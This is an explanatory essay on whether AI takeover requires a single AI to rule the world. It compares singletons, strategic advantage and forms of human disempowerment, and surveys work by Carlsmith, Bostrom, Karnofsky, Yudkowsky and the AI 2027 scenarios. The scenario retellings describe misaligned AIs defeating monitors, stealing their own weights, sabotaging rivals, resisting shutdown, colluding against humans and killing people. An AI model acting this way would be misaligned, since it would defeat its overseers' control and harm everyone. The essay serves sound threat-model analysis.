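# Does disempowering humanity require a single AI to control the world?

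## World control, decisive advantage and human disempowerment are different thresholds

Researchers use the term "AI takeover" for a possible future in which artificial intelligence systems seize power and humans lose it. In the best-known version, a research group builds one system, which grows far more capable than people, escapes its makers and takes over the world. But people might also lose control of their future without any single system ruling the world. The difference matters in practice because a government that expects a single AI to take over will watch for one runaway system, and may be reassured if several companies are building AI at a similar pace.

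Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a comparison to distinguish human disempowerment from control of the world by a single AI. No single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have little power relative to humans. Similarly, many AI systems of similar ability could compete and bargain with one another without people taking part. Carlsmith's argument concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals or behaviour conflict with what their developers or humanity intend, and it has no premise about a single winner. It requires only that the combined power-seeking of such systems, however many there are, results in a permanent loss of power by nearly all humans.

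Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that more intelligent machines would control ours. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but sees many flaws in it. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never came to control the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas humans will shape many features of the systems they build. These objections weaken the forecast about machines, but not the narrower point that one group can lose its say to another group that has no ruler.

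### What a singleton is

The usual word for world control in this literature is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

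The definition does not specify who or what makes the decisions. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives may set its direction. A superintelligent singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, so people would hardly notice it from day to day. A singleton does not need a central organ. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same values, Bostrom would count those individuals or cultures and their common values together as one agency, and therefore as a singleton.

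The definition is strict enough that a government of the whole Earth would not meet it if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. That forecast does not imply that human disempowerment requires one. Humans might first lose their influence to many competing AIs, and a singleton might form among the survivors much later, as a result of the new balance of power.

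### Decisive and major strategic advantage

A singleton is a state of the world, and an agent may hold a decisive strategic advantage before that state exists. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. A superintelligence with such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, but it could also leave it unused. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way to use it, in which the leader forcibly stops every other AI programme and so makes its own dominance permanent.

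The capability needed to dominate the world depends on how capable everyone else is. The topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

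Carlsmith uses a weaker definition, under which an AI has a decisive strategic advantage when it could kill or disempower all humans by trying. An AI can meet this definition without meeting Bostrom's if there are other AIs. Suppose one AI could release a pathogen against which people had no defence. Carlsmith observes that AI systems may be immune to biological weapons, so the attacker could end human power and still face rival AIs that were a match for it. Any AI that meets Bostrom's definition also meets Carlsmith's, because an agent able to dominate the whole world can disempower the humans in it. People who agree about the facts may therefore disagree about whether any AI will gain "a decisive strategic advantage" because they define the term differently.

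The term has also moved into the study of relations between states, where its meaning has shifted again to include durability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how other governments might react if the United States acquired powerful AI well before them, uses it to mean the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. The paper treats it as deeply uncertain whether such a position is technically possible, but adds that fear of it could drive governments' decisions anyway.

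An AI could cause a disaster without ever being able to control the world. It might, for example, launch an attack that destroyed both human civilisation and itself. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore uses a lower threshold than world domination, the major strategic advantage. An AI has one if its technology and other strengths are enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, which Sotala defines as serious harm to people's well-being across the world and at least ten million deaths.

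Ten million deaths would be roughly one person in eight hundred. That would be a terrible disaster, but it could leave human institutions in charge. The major strategic advantage therefore measures the capacity to do harm, and we can infer little from it about who would govern afterwards.

Sotala's second reason for the lower bar concerns timing. An AI that could eventually dominate the world seems to have good reason to wait until it can, unless it has a rival that may act first. In that case, each system does best to act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several unaligned and not very capable systems reason this way, turn on their makers and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Humans keep their power in that scenario, though perhaps less securely, since a disaster on this scale could weaken institutions and make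 it easier for a later system to do worse.

### What humans would lose

"Disempowerment" needs to be defined as carefully as "control". In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three forms of it. He starts from the difference between power *over* people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and power *to* do things.

*Domination* means being subject to illegitimate power. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who fills which position, but does so with their consent and for their benefit, so it would be strange to call them disempowered. An AI that forced people to work towards its own ends would dominate them. On one philosophical view, an AI that could do this would dominate people even if it never did. Bales grants that capable AIs running armies and economies would probably have this ability, and focuses on whether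 they would use it.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, meaning to get food and shelter, form social ties, and do things they find meaningful. An AI could cause this without giving anyone orders, by taking the resources people live on.

*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it in which humans have no say. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be.

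These forms can occur separately, and they depend on different conditions. Domination is most plausible within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of capability. An AI below this zone cannot control people, while one above it has little use for their labour and little reason to fear their resistance. Incapacitation through the loss of resources is not limited to this zone, because an AI that wanted enough of the Earth's land and energy could take them even from people who posed no threat and offered nothing useful. It does require an AI with very large goals, since a system that wanted only a modest and temporary result would have no reason to take everything.

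Disenfranchisement comes closest to what most writers on takeover fear. It also comes closest to a lasting loss of influence over how civilisation develops for nearly all humans, but the two differ over human dictatorship. Bales counts even a single human dictator's whims as human influence, so a dictatorship would not disenfranchise humanity even though it would take influence from nearly all humans.

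Permanence is a separate requirement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. They might remain numerous and prosperous. Handing a task to a machine does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still, through their institutions, challenge the machine's decisions and change the arrangement.

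Bales shows that AIs can gain power without humans losing it. Illegitimate power over others does come at someone's expense, because it requires someone to dominate, but the power to do things need not. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and the patients gain too. Arguments that AIs will seek power are mostly about this second kind, because money, computing and technology help with almost any goal. To conclude that humans would be disempowered, these arguments must add that the AIs would take what people need or turn their new abilities against people.

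Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If AI systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would lose control over whether they eat, even if no AI gained control of anything. This definition is deliberately broad, and under it some loss of control has long been possible. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree, relative to a particular group and level of goal. A town that cannot keep its power grid running has lost control of something important, but that does not mean humanity has been disempowered.

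### Neither one entails the other

With these definitions in hand, all four combinations of singleton and disempowerment are possible.

| | Nearly all humans lastingly lose influence | Humans keep influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A singleton exists** | One misaligned AI rules the world | A democratic world republic governs, with humans in charge |
| **No singleton exists** | Many misaligned AIs compete and bargain, and humans have no part in the decisions | Rival states share the world, roughly as they do now |

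The world republic shows that a singleton is not sufficient for disempowerment by AI, and the competing AIs show that it is not necessary. Some of Bostrom's cases are harder to classify. Humanity keeps its power under a friendly superintelligence if the people living under it decide its goals and can change them, but not if it merely looks after them well. A human world dictator also counts as disempowering humanity, even though no AI has gained influence, so it helps to ask who has gained influence as well as who has lost it.

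Exclusion can last because the excluded are weak, even if no agency is keeping them out. This answers a possible objection to the lower left cell, that if humans can never recover their influence, something must be stopping them, and an agency that can always stop challengers sounds very like a singleton. Humans, for example, have no joint policy of keeping chimpanzees out of government. The gap in ability keeps chimpanzees out, and would continue to do so however bitterly humans fought among themselves.

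These definitions don't establish how probable each cell is. They show only that a world of many AIs *could* leave humans without power. In practice, nearly every path to disempowerment might still run through a single dominant system, depending on how AI develops and how AIs treat one another. Carlsmith judges that if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways, and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth, the human position looks tenuous whether or not one of them becomes dominant. This conclusion depends heavily on the first condition, so someone who expects many capable systems to stay on the human side can accept the argument and remain fairly calm.

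### Four types of advantage, and what counts as one AI

Carlsmith later extended his weaker sense of decisive strategic advantage from single AIs to groups of them, which gives four types:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could disempower all humans without the cooperation of any other AI.
- **Coordination:** a set of AI agents could do it by acting together, and they are able to coordinate.
- **Short-term correlation:** humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought power within a fairly short period, even with no coordination.
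- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen if they all did so over a fairly long period.

Carlsmith admits that the two correlation types stretch the term, since agents that act separately may not share a strategy. All four types also assume that AIs seek power. Bales mentions possibilities they don't cover, such as a group of humans using AI to seize power from everyone else, or AI making the world too complex for people to understand and steer.

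The line between the unilateral and coordination types depends on how one counts agents. Suppose that ten thousand copies of one model together disempower humanity. A single AI has done this if the copies count as one agent, but a coalition has if they count as separate agents. In the second case, one also has to explain how the copies reached an agreement and kept to it.

As a rough rule, Carlsmith counts a set of AI instances as one agent if they share a lineage and are working towards the same outcome in the world, described without reference to which of them brings it about. Copies of the same model with such a goal are one agent, along with later versions that keep the goal and new systems that the old ones train to have it. Systems from different laboratories that happen to want similar things are separate agents. Copies that each care about what happens to their own particular instance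 are also separate, because this puts them at odds. In Carlsmith's comparison with cloning a person, a selfish person's clones are rivals and an altruist's clones are in effect the same agent, but two friends who share altruistic values are still two people. He does not insist on the rule, and thinks most of his analysis would hold under a different one.

Legal scholars have reached a related view for practical reasons. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how a court could deter a harmful AI when the culprit might be any of many copies. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two. If instead each is happy so long as *either* of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, and the law must treat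 them as one. This approach counts agents by the structure of their goals and, unlike Carlsmith's, ignores lineage. Two AIs from rival companies whose goals were related like those of the second pair of twins would presumably be one agent for Arbel and colleagues and two for Carlsmith.

In Bostrom's note, even individuals with no common origin can form a single agency at the level of the whole world if they share values. A thousand AIs from a dozen companies that had converged on the same values would be many agents by Carlsmith's rule but could still form a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A dispute over whether takeover ends with "one AI" or "many" can therefore be partly about wording, with both sides describing the same event.

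The number of agents may not be a fixed fact about a model either. *The Artificial Self*, a study of how AIs represent themselves, points out that a system could coherently identify with its weights (the numbers that training leaves in the model), with the character it plays, or with a whole family of models. An AI that identified with its weights might resist being replaced by a successor, while one that identified with the family might regard replacement as something like growing older. In the study's experiments, telling an AI to adopt a different scale of identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. The experiments used present systems, whose sense of identity the study describes as incoherent and malleable, so the results may not carry over to more capable ones. If they do, instructions could determine whether ten thousand copies are a single agent or ten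 thousand potential rivals.

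## The case that takeover ends with one AI in control

People who expect one AI to take over usually count its copies as a single agent, even when there are hundreds of thousands of them. They argue that this agent could pull so far ahead that neither humans nor other AIs could stop it. Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more pessimistic one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes one possible course of events month by month. In the "race" ending, one of two, a single AI is left without a rival by 2029.

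### The argument in five premises

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than people in virtually every field, might be able to dominate the world just because it was first. He calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage. Wu (2022) sets out the main reasons in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation that answers Bostrom's case point by point. A growing company becomes less efficient as it hires people with their own interests, whereas every part of an AI can serve the same goal. The parts of such an AI would also have no motive to leak secrets, as employees do. Even a rival that learned the leader's method would need time to rebuild its own system around it.

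An AI with the advantage might not use it to take control. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom answers that what holds people back may not hold back a machine. Human leaders are often unsure of themselves, need many others to go along with them, and dislike large gambles. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains, people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would take that bet at any odds better than even.

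We also can't assume that a superintelligence would use its power kindly. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Taken together, the three works support an argument with these premises:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself or design its successors, and soon moves far beyond human ability.
2. It does so far enough ahead of its rivals to be stronger than humans and all other AIs.
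3. Its goals conflict with what people want, and power would help it achieve them.
4. It succeeds in taking power from humans and from rival AIs.
5. Once in control it can stop every later challenge, so humans never recover their influence.

If all five are true, one misaligned AI rules the world permanently. The three works differ in how confidently they expect this. In Betz's reconstruction of Bostrom's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the conclusion is a *plausible* default: an explosion in machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and if it happens, human civilisation may well end. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. Neither conclusion, as stated, specifies how many AIs there are.

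### How two scenarios reach a single ruler

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story that Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate their argument. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable and runs it overnight on mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs (the processors that run AI). During the run, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic's monitors can no longer interpret, and the safeguards against escape stop working. Galvanic will train Sable further on the thinking behind its successful answers, so Sable repeats certain thoughts as it solves problems in order to strengthen them in later versions. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies running on their networks begin to coordinate.

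The copies steal Sable's weights and set up an independent instance on 2,000 GPUs. Over the following months they make money, befriend isolated people and look for ways into biological laboratories. Then other companies' AI becomes their main worry. Sable ruins rivals' training runs, stirs up scandals and plants subtle flaws in chips, but it cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection.

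Sable's solution is a virus that causes a mild cold and, about a month later, cancer. Patients need individually designed treatments, so people devote every GPU in the world to running a smaller version of Sable that can design them. A tenth of humanity dies within six months of the outbreak, and robots begin to replace the missing workers. The pandemic weakens human resistance and takes away the computing power that a rival AI would need.

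In AI 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using it, after executives warn that slowing down would lose the lead over China.

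Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup, since people could probably still switch it off. It gives officials excellent advice, and they trust it with more and more authority. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future.

DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing. In 2028 the two agree to support each other's interests against humans, although their goals differ. Each persuades its country's military to arm by pointing to the other side's weapons. In 2029 they propose a treaty under which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Governments believe it will serve both countries, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills humanity with biological weapons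 because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

### What a single ruler adds to the argument

Sable's attacks on other AI projects show one reason the argument includes a single ruler. Another powerful AI might protect people, either out of concern for them or to stop a competitor from gaining an advantage. If one AI has beaten all the others, no such protector is left, and the argument doesn't depend on what the others would have wanted.

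A single AI in control would also not have to bargain. Fighting is destructive and its outcome uncertain, so agents of similar strength often do better to trade or divide what they want. An AI that could overpower everyone at little risk would have much less reason to offer anyone a deal. It might still leave people alone if it cared about them, or if taking what they had was not worth the effort, so the argument needs the premise about goals even when the AI's advantage is overwhelming.

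Finally, having a single AI in control makes the takeover last. Bostrom argues that an agency with a large technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its security. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it could also prevent challenges from within, and such an order might be "perpetually stable".

### Removing the premises one at a time

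If humans would lose control even with one of these premises false, that premise supports the prediction about who ends up in control, but the danger doesn't depend on it.

**Rapid self-improvement.** Sable tries to improve itself early on but fails, because further training would change its goals and it is not yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It becomes superintelligent only three years after leaving the laboratory, when the pandemic has killed much of humanity and the survivors depend on its machines. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they chose an especially slow version and find a direct leap to superintelligence "entirely plausible". Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could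 outnumber people and coordinate against them.

Even before its leap, Sable is a very capable system. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video retelling that removed several of Sable's unusual abilities, and suggests that stronger versions of present technology might be enough. Without rapid self-improvement, the danger therefore remains, but it is probably smaller because people would have longer to notice that something was wrong and correct it. Slower progress weakens the forecast of a single ruler more, because rivals would also have longer to catch up.

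**A lead over rivals.** This premise combines the claim that AI becomes stronger than humans with the claim that one AI becomes stronger than all the rest. Only the first is needed for humans to be at risk. In the AI 2027 scenario, people have lost control by the start of 2028, and two misaligned AIs share the world for more than a year afterwards. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that China "maintains near-parity" after stealing the leading American model.

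A scenario shows what its writers had to assume, though it isn't evidence that events would go this way. Instead of assuming that one AI has a lead over its rivals, this scenario assumes that the rival, DeepCent's AI, has goals that aren't loyal to people. If DeepCent's AI had been loyal to people and strong enough to resist, the two AIs would not have made their deal. Anyone who doesn't assume such a lead must therefore explain why the other AIs would fail to protect humans.

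**Misaligned goals.** Without misaligned goals, one AI could still dominate the world, but it would do so on behalf of whoever controlled it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought that expects the first state or company to build superintelligence to keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Most people might then lose their influence to that small group, but not to an AI. The argument about AI takeover therefore fails without this premise, even though its forecast of a single ruler could still come true.

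**A successful seizure of power.** This premise also covers both humans and rival AIs. Agent-5 reaches an agreement with its rival instead of defeating it, and humans still lose. Defeating humans is harder to drop from the premise, because there is no takeover if people can stop every attempt. A Lawfare review of the book lists whether people could do this among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled.

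Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. A person can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison supports their view that doubts about a particular plan, such as Sable's virus, do little to make people safe. But chess players start with equal pieces, while Sable starts with 2,000 stolen GPUs in a world that humans run. Greater skill might overcome that disadvantage, but how much skill that would take is among the things Lawfare's reviewer considers unproven.

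A single AI ruler would make it easier to explain why humans who survived a takeover never regained power, since there would be no conflict among the powerful for them to exploit. But weakness alone could keep humans out of power, as it does chimpanzees, and extinction would be permanent whoever caused it.

The premises about outpacing and defeating other AIs therefore support the forecast that a single AI will rule. Humans could lose control under weaker conditions, if misaligned AIs are together able to overpower people and no one strong enough prevents it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they say their story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic". But elsewhere on the site, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they sketch an alternative with no breakthrough. AI slowly spreads through the economy, people patch each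 problem as it appears, and one day coordinated AIs become able to cut humanity out.

### How close the leading companies are

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The scenario assumes the race stays close, with two strong competitors each one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

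Even if the race is close now, a small lead could become decisive once AI does most of the research, because the same delay would then create a much larger gap in capability. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months. A project that is *t* months ahead is then 2^(t/d) times as capable as its rival. A project with a two-month lead would be about 12 per cent more capable if capability doubled every year, four times as capable if it doubled every month, and about four hundred times as capable if it doubled every week. These figures are only illustrative, because capability has no natural unit.

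*The three main doctrines* reports a stronger view, that once AI automates research any gap can only grow. Steady exponential growth isn't enough to widen the gap in proportion, because if two projects double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio increases only if the leader's growth keeps speeding up or its rival grows more slowly. AI 2027 assumes a slower rival. In its scenario, by August 2027 AI multiplies the pace of research by 25 at OpenBrain but by only 10 at DeepCent, which has half as much computing power.

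Other things could keep rivals close to the leader. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as humans, but they speed up progress in algorithms only about fiftyfold because they run short of computing power for experiments. Leaders may also reach diminishing returns, and Wu points out that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. During such a delay, a rival only has to find a way to block the leader, which is usually easier than becoming able to rule the world.

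Released models may also be a poor guide to who leads. They could be equally capable while the systems that companies keep for their own research differ greatly, or they could differ while the internal systems are equally capable. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-5 internally for months before the public can, and humans lose control during that time.

### Why one ruler may still be the greatest danger

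A defender of the single-agent account can accept that humans might lose control to several AIs and still argue that a single ruler is the most likely way to lose it completely and for good. Several AIs may soon become one, either by fighting until one wins or by agreeing to merge, as Agent-5 and its Chinese rival do in AI 2027. While those two share the world, people have lost control but are alive, and many are rich. They die the year after the merged AI, Consensus-1, replaces both. The scenario attributes their deaths to the need for land, so it does not show that rivalry had been protecting them, but by then no other AI could have intervened.

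Bostrom gives a more general reason. When one state goes badly wrong, others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, better technology may arrive from abroad, and reformers may copy more successful societies. These processes are slow and often fail, and they might do little for humans in a world run by many AIs. But they could not operate at all under a single misaligned ruler of the world. Someone who most fears a total and permanent loss therefore has reason to worry most about a single ruler, even if people could lose nearly all their influence without one.

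## The case that several AIs acting together are enough

One way to stop a powerful AI from taking over is to have other powerful AIs restrain it. If this works, no single AI can rule the world, but people then depend on the AIs doing the restraining. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith argues that this dependence is dangerous too, because AIs that can restrain one another may also be able to disempower humanity together.

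### From mutual restraint to joint advantage

Carlsmith imagines a world with many superintelligent AIs, some of them doing crucial work in the economy and the armed forces. People there might need one AI to defend their networks against another AI's hacking. They might need an AI to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they could no longer follow, and a country facing an army run by AI might need such an army itself. Step by step, the argument runs:

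1. At some point people build an AI, called A, that could disempower all humans unless other powerful AIs opposed it.
2. People use three more AIs, B, C and D, to oppose it.
3. If all four worked together, people would have nothing strong enough to stop them.
4. The four AIs are able to work together.
5. The four AIs could therefore disempower all humans if they chose to.

The claim about their combined strength follows almost directly from the starting point. If only B, C and D are holding A back, A can succeed as soon as they stop. They would not have to attack anyone. The AI defending a network could ignore a break-in, and the AI supervising an assistant could approve work it knew to be harmful. A does have to be part of the group, since B, C and D might fail if A sided with the humans.

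Even powerful AIs may be unable to work together. A bank may give two employees different keys to the same vault. Together they could rob it, but the bank is still safer than if one person held both keys, because each would have to find out that the other was willing and agree on a plan without getting caught. Similarly, B might run on computers with no connection to A's, or people might read every message between them. Carlsmith raises this objection to his own argument. He thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat better than people, and that researchers have neglected it. He expects it to be difficult against far more capable AIs working in settings that people can't understand.

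Cutting off communication between AIs might not prevent them from acting together. An AI that saw others begin a rebellion could join in, expecting a share of the gains, even if it had never communicated with them.

The starting point is also uncertain, because people might restrain A with AI tools that have no goals of their own, or with ordinary technology whose properties they can check. For example, a program proven free of security flaws would protect a network however many AIs conspired against it. People could also do some of the work themselves, and in some domains defence may be easier than attack. Carlsmith still thinks it likely that people will come to depend on AIs to restrain other AIs, and he thinks this is more likely than one AI being able to take over alone.

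None of this implies that the AIs would use their joint power. A country's soldiers could probably overthrow its government if they all decided to, but most governments survive, partly because most soldiers don't want a coup and partly because those who do have trouble organising one in secret. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our comfort about such groups depends on their members' good intentions, and whether the other safeguards would work for AIs. If those safeguards fail, people have to rely on what the AIs want. Adding AI guards makes it harder for one system to take over, but it can also increase that reliance.

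### Winning by numbers

Carlsmith's example involves superintelligent AIs, whereas Karnofsky's AIs have roughly human abilities and would rely on their numbers. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and supposes that a developer trains the first human-level AI in about 2036. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year.

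Three hundred million copies would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies, and if it took a tenth as much, there would be three billion. The developer must also be able to pay for the same amount of computing a second time. Karnofsky expects it could, because investors would want to run a system that had just proved so valuable.

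In Karnofsky's account, the AIs start as three hundred million workers without bodies, who would not defeat several billion people straight away. They earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there are billions of them. Most behave well in the meantime, much as people planning a revolution avoid small attacks that are sure to fail. They also need somewhere to operate without the risk that people will switch them off. Human allies might rent property for them, or the AIs might disguise their activity on a company's own servers as their normal work.

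Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power will protect everyone because many companies and governments will have AIs. He replies that if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to coordinate, the balance that matters is between all the AIs and all the humans. His arithmetic doesn't show that they would be willing, because it is based on copies of one model. If those copies pursued a common goal, they would count as a single agent under Carlsmith's rule. The figures are therefore better support for the claim that one AI could win without being superintelligent than for the claim that AIs from different companies would join forces.

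### Why a deal might leave people out

Yudkowsky tries to supply the missing reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of obstacles to surviving advanced AI. He discusses a plan to have AIs with different goals check each other's work. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, inspects the designs. People hope the second AI will reject a dangerous design because it has no interest in staples.

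But the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that let its designs through. If the inspector could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, approving the design would benefit both. In a simpler version, the designer hides the program for a new superintelligence inside its design. The inspector can tell from reading the program that it will divide the universe between the two AIs, but people can't. Yudkowsky concludes that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out, because humans could not reason about the superintelligences' code well enough to take part.

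*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* describes the jointly built AI in more detail. Suppose that each AI's goals can be written as a function that scores possible futures: U₁ for one AI, U₂ for another, and so on. The AIs could build a successor that maximises a weighted sum,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

and hand all their resources to it. The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) would reflect what each had managed to bargain for. Once the successor was in charge, no AI would need to trust the others. An AI could in principle add a term for human values, but it would then be sharing the universe with one more party, and it has no reason to do that unless it cares about people.

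The essay also gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on code-reading. Two industrial nations want a tribe's land, and they hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the two nations' representatives meet constantly and understand each other well, while the tribe meets with them only occasionally. The rival nation hears about the offer and makes the first nation a better one, and the two nations divide the land. The tribe loses because it can't bargain as often or as skilfully as the nations can.

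These arguments give AIs a motive to exclude people, provided the AIs can trust each other more easily than they can trust us. Yudkowsky states the outcome for twenty superintelligences as obvious and doesn't derive it. He also says that human-level intelligences could not verify the staple-maker's commitment. Karnofsky's human-level AIs would therefore have to cooperate as people do, through shared interests, promises and mutual dependence. Such cooperation can be enough for some purposes. The blogger Sean Goedecke recounts how a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack another company during an internal evaluation in May 2026, though dividing a conquered world would be much harder.

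### A settlement among three AIs

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario shows how such a deal might develop among AIs that don't trust each other. In this variation on AI 2027, OpenBrain's two American competitors merge, and their AI, Elara-3, is loyal to people. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, and so is Deep-1, the leading Chinese system.

In September 2027, Agent-4 suspects that its makers are about to discover its real goals. It uses its role in protecting OpenBrain's networks to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1 receives the copy and has to decide what to do with it. Each AI would like to cooperate for as long as that is useful and then seize power alone, but neither is able to seize power alone. Deep-1 has computers and the trust of its developers, while Agent-4 has better algorithms. They form a joint workforce of hundreds of thousands of copies and continue to need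 each other.

The American government then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and Agent-4's Chinese hosts suspend it too. Before they do, it copies itself to computers around the world. In November it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen begin to use it. Some give it control of drones and missiles, and it hacks into the military systems of others. It also works with terrorist groups to make dangerous viruses. Its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, gains control of much of China's military technology.

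Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would lower their chances, because the United States has more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be far ahead. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones. The United States retaliates against Iran's drone forces but goes no further, so the world war the AIs needed doesn't come.

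The two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies, and the misaligned AIs will leave Earth alone. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the backing of a much stronger state. Elara-3 reports the whole offer to the White House, which accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty.

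Elara-3 might become strong enough to crush the others, and the others might finish a decisive weapon, so each side could gain by breaking the agreement. The parties therefore shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger system. The United States uses mass surveillance to look for biological weapons. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public treaty and the secret division of space. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes most of 2028. In later decades the AIs receive their shares of space, and humanity settles the rest.

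### What the threat was worth

The 10 per cent estimate explains why the misaligned AIs wanted a deal. If they cared only about their expected share of space, a certain 75 per cent would be far better than a 10 per cent chance of getting everything.

The American side's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. Suppose that refusing gave it a 90 per cent chance of keeping all of space and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all. A guaranteed quarter would then be the better choice only for someone who valued the first quarter at least nine times as much as the other three quarters together. Many people might, since one quarter would already be far more than humanity could use for a very long time. War would also kill people even if the Americans won. In the scenario, Elara-3 settles for both of these reasons. The misaligned AIs therefore got most of their bargaining power from the harm they could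 do while losing.

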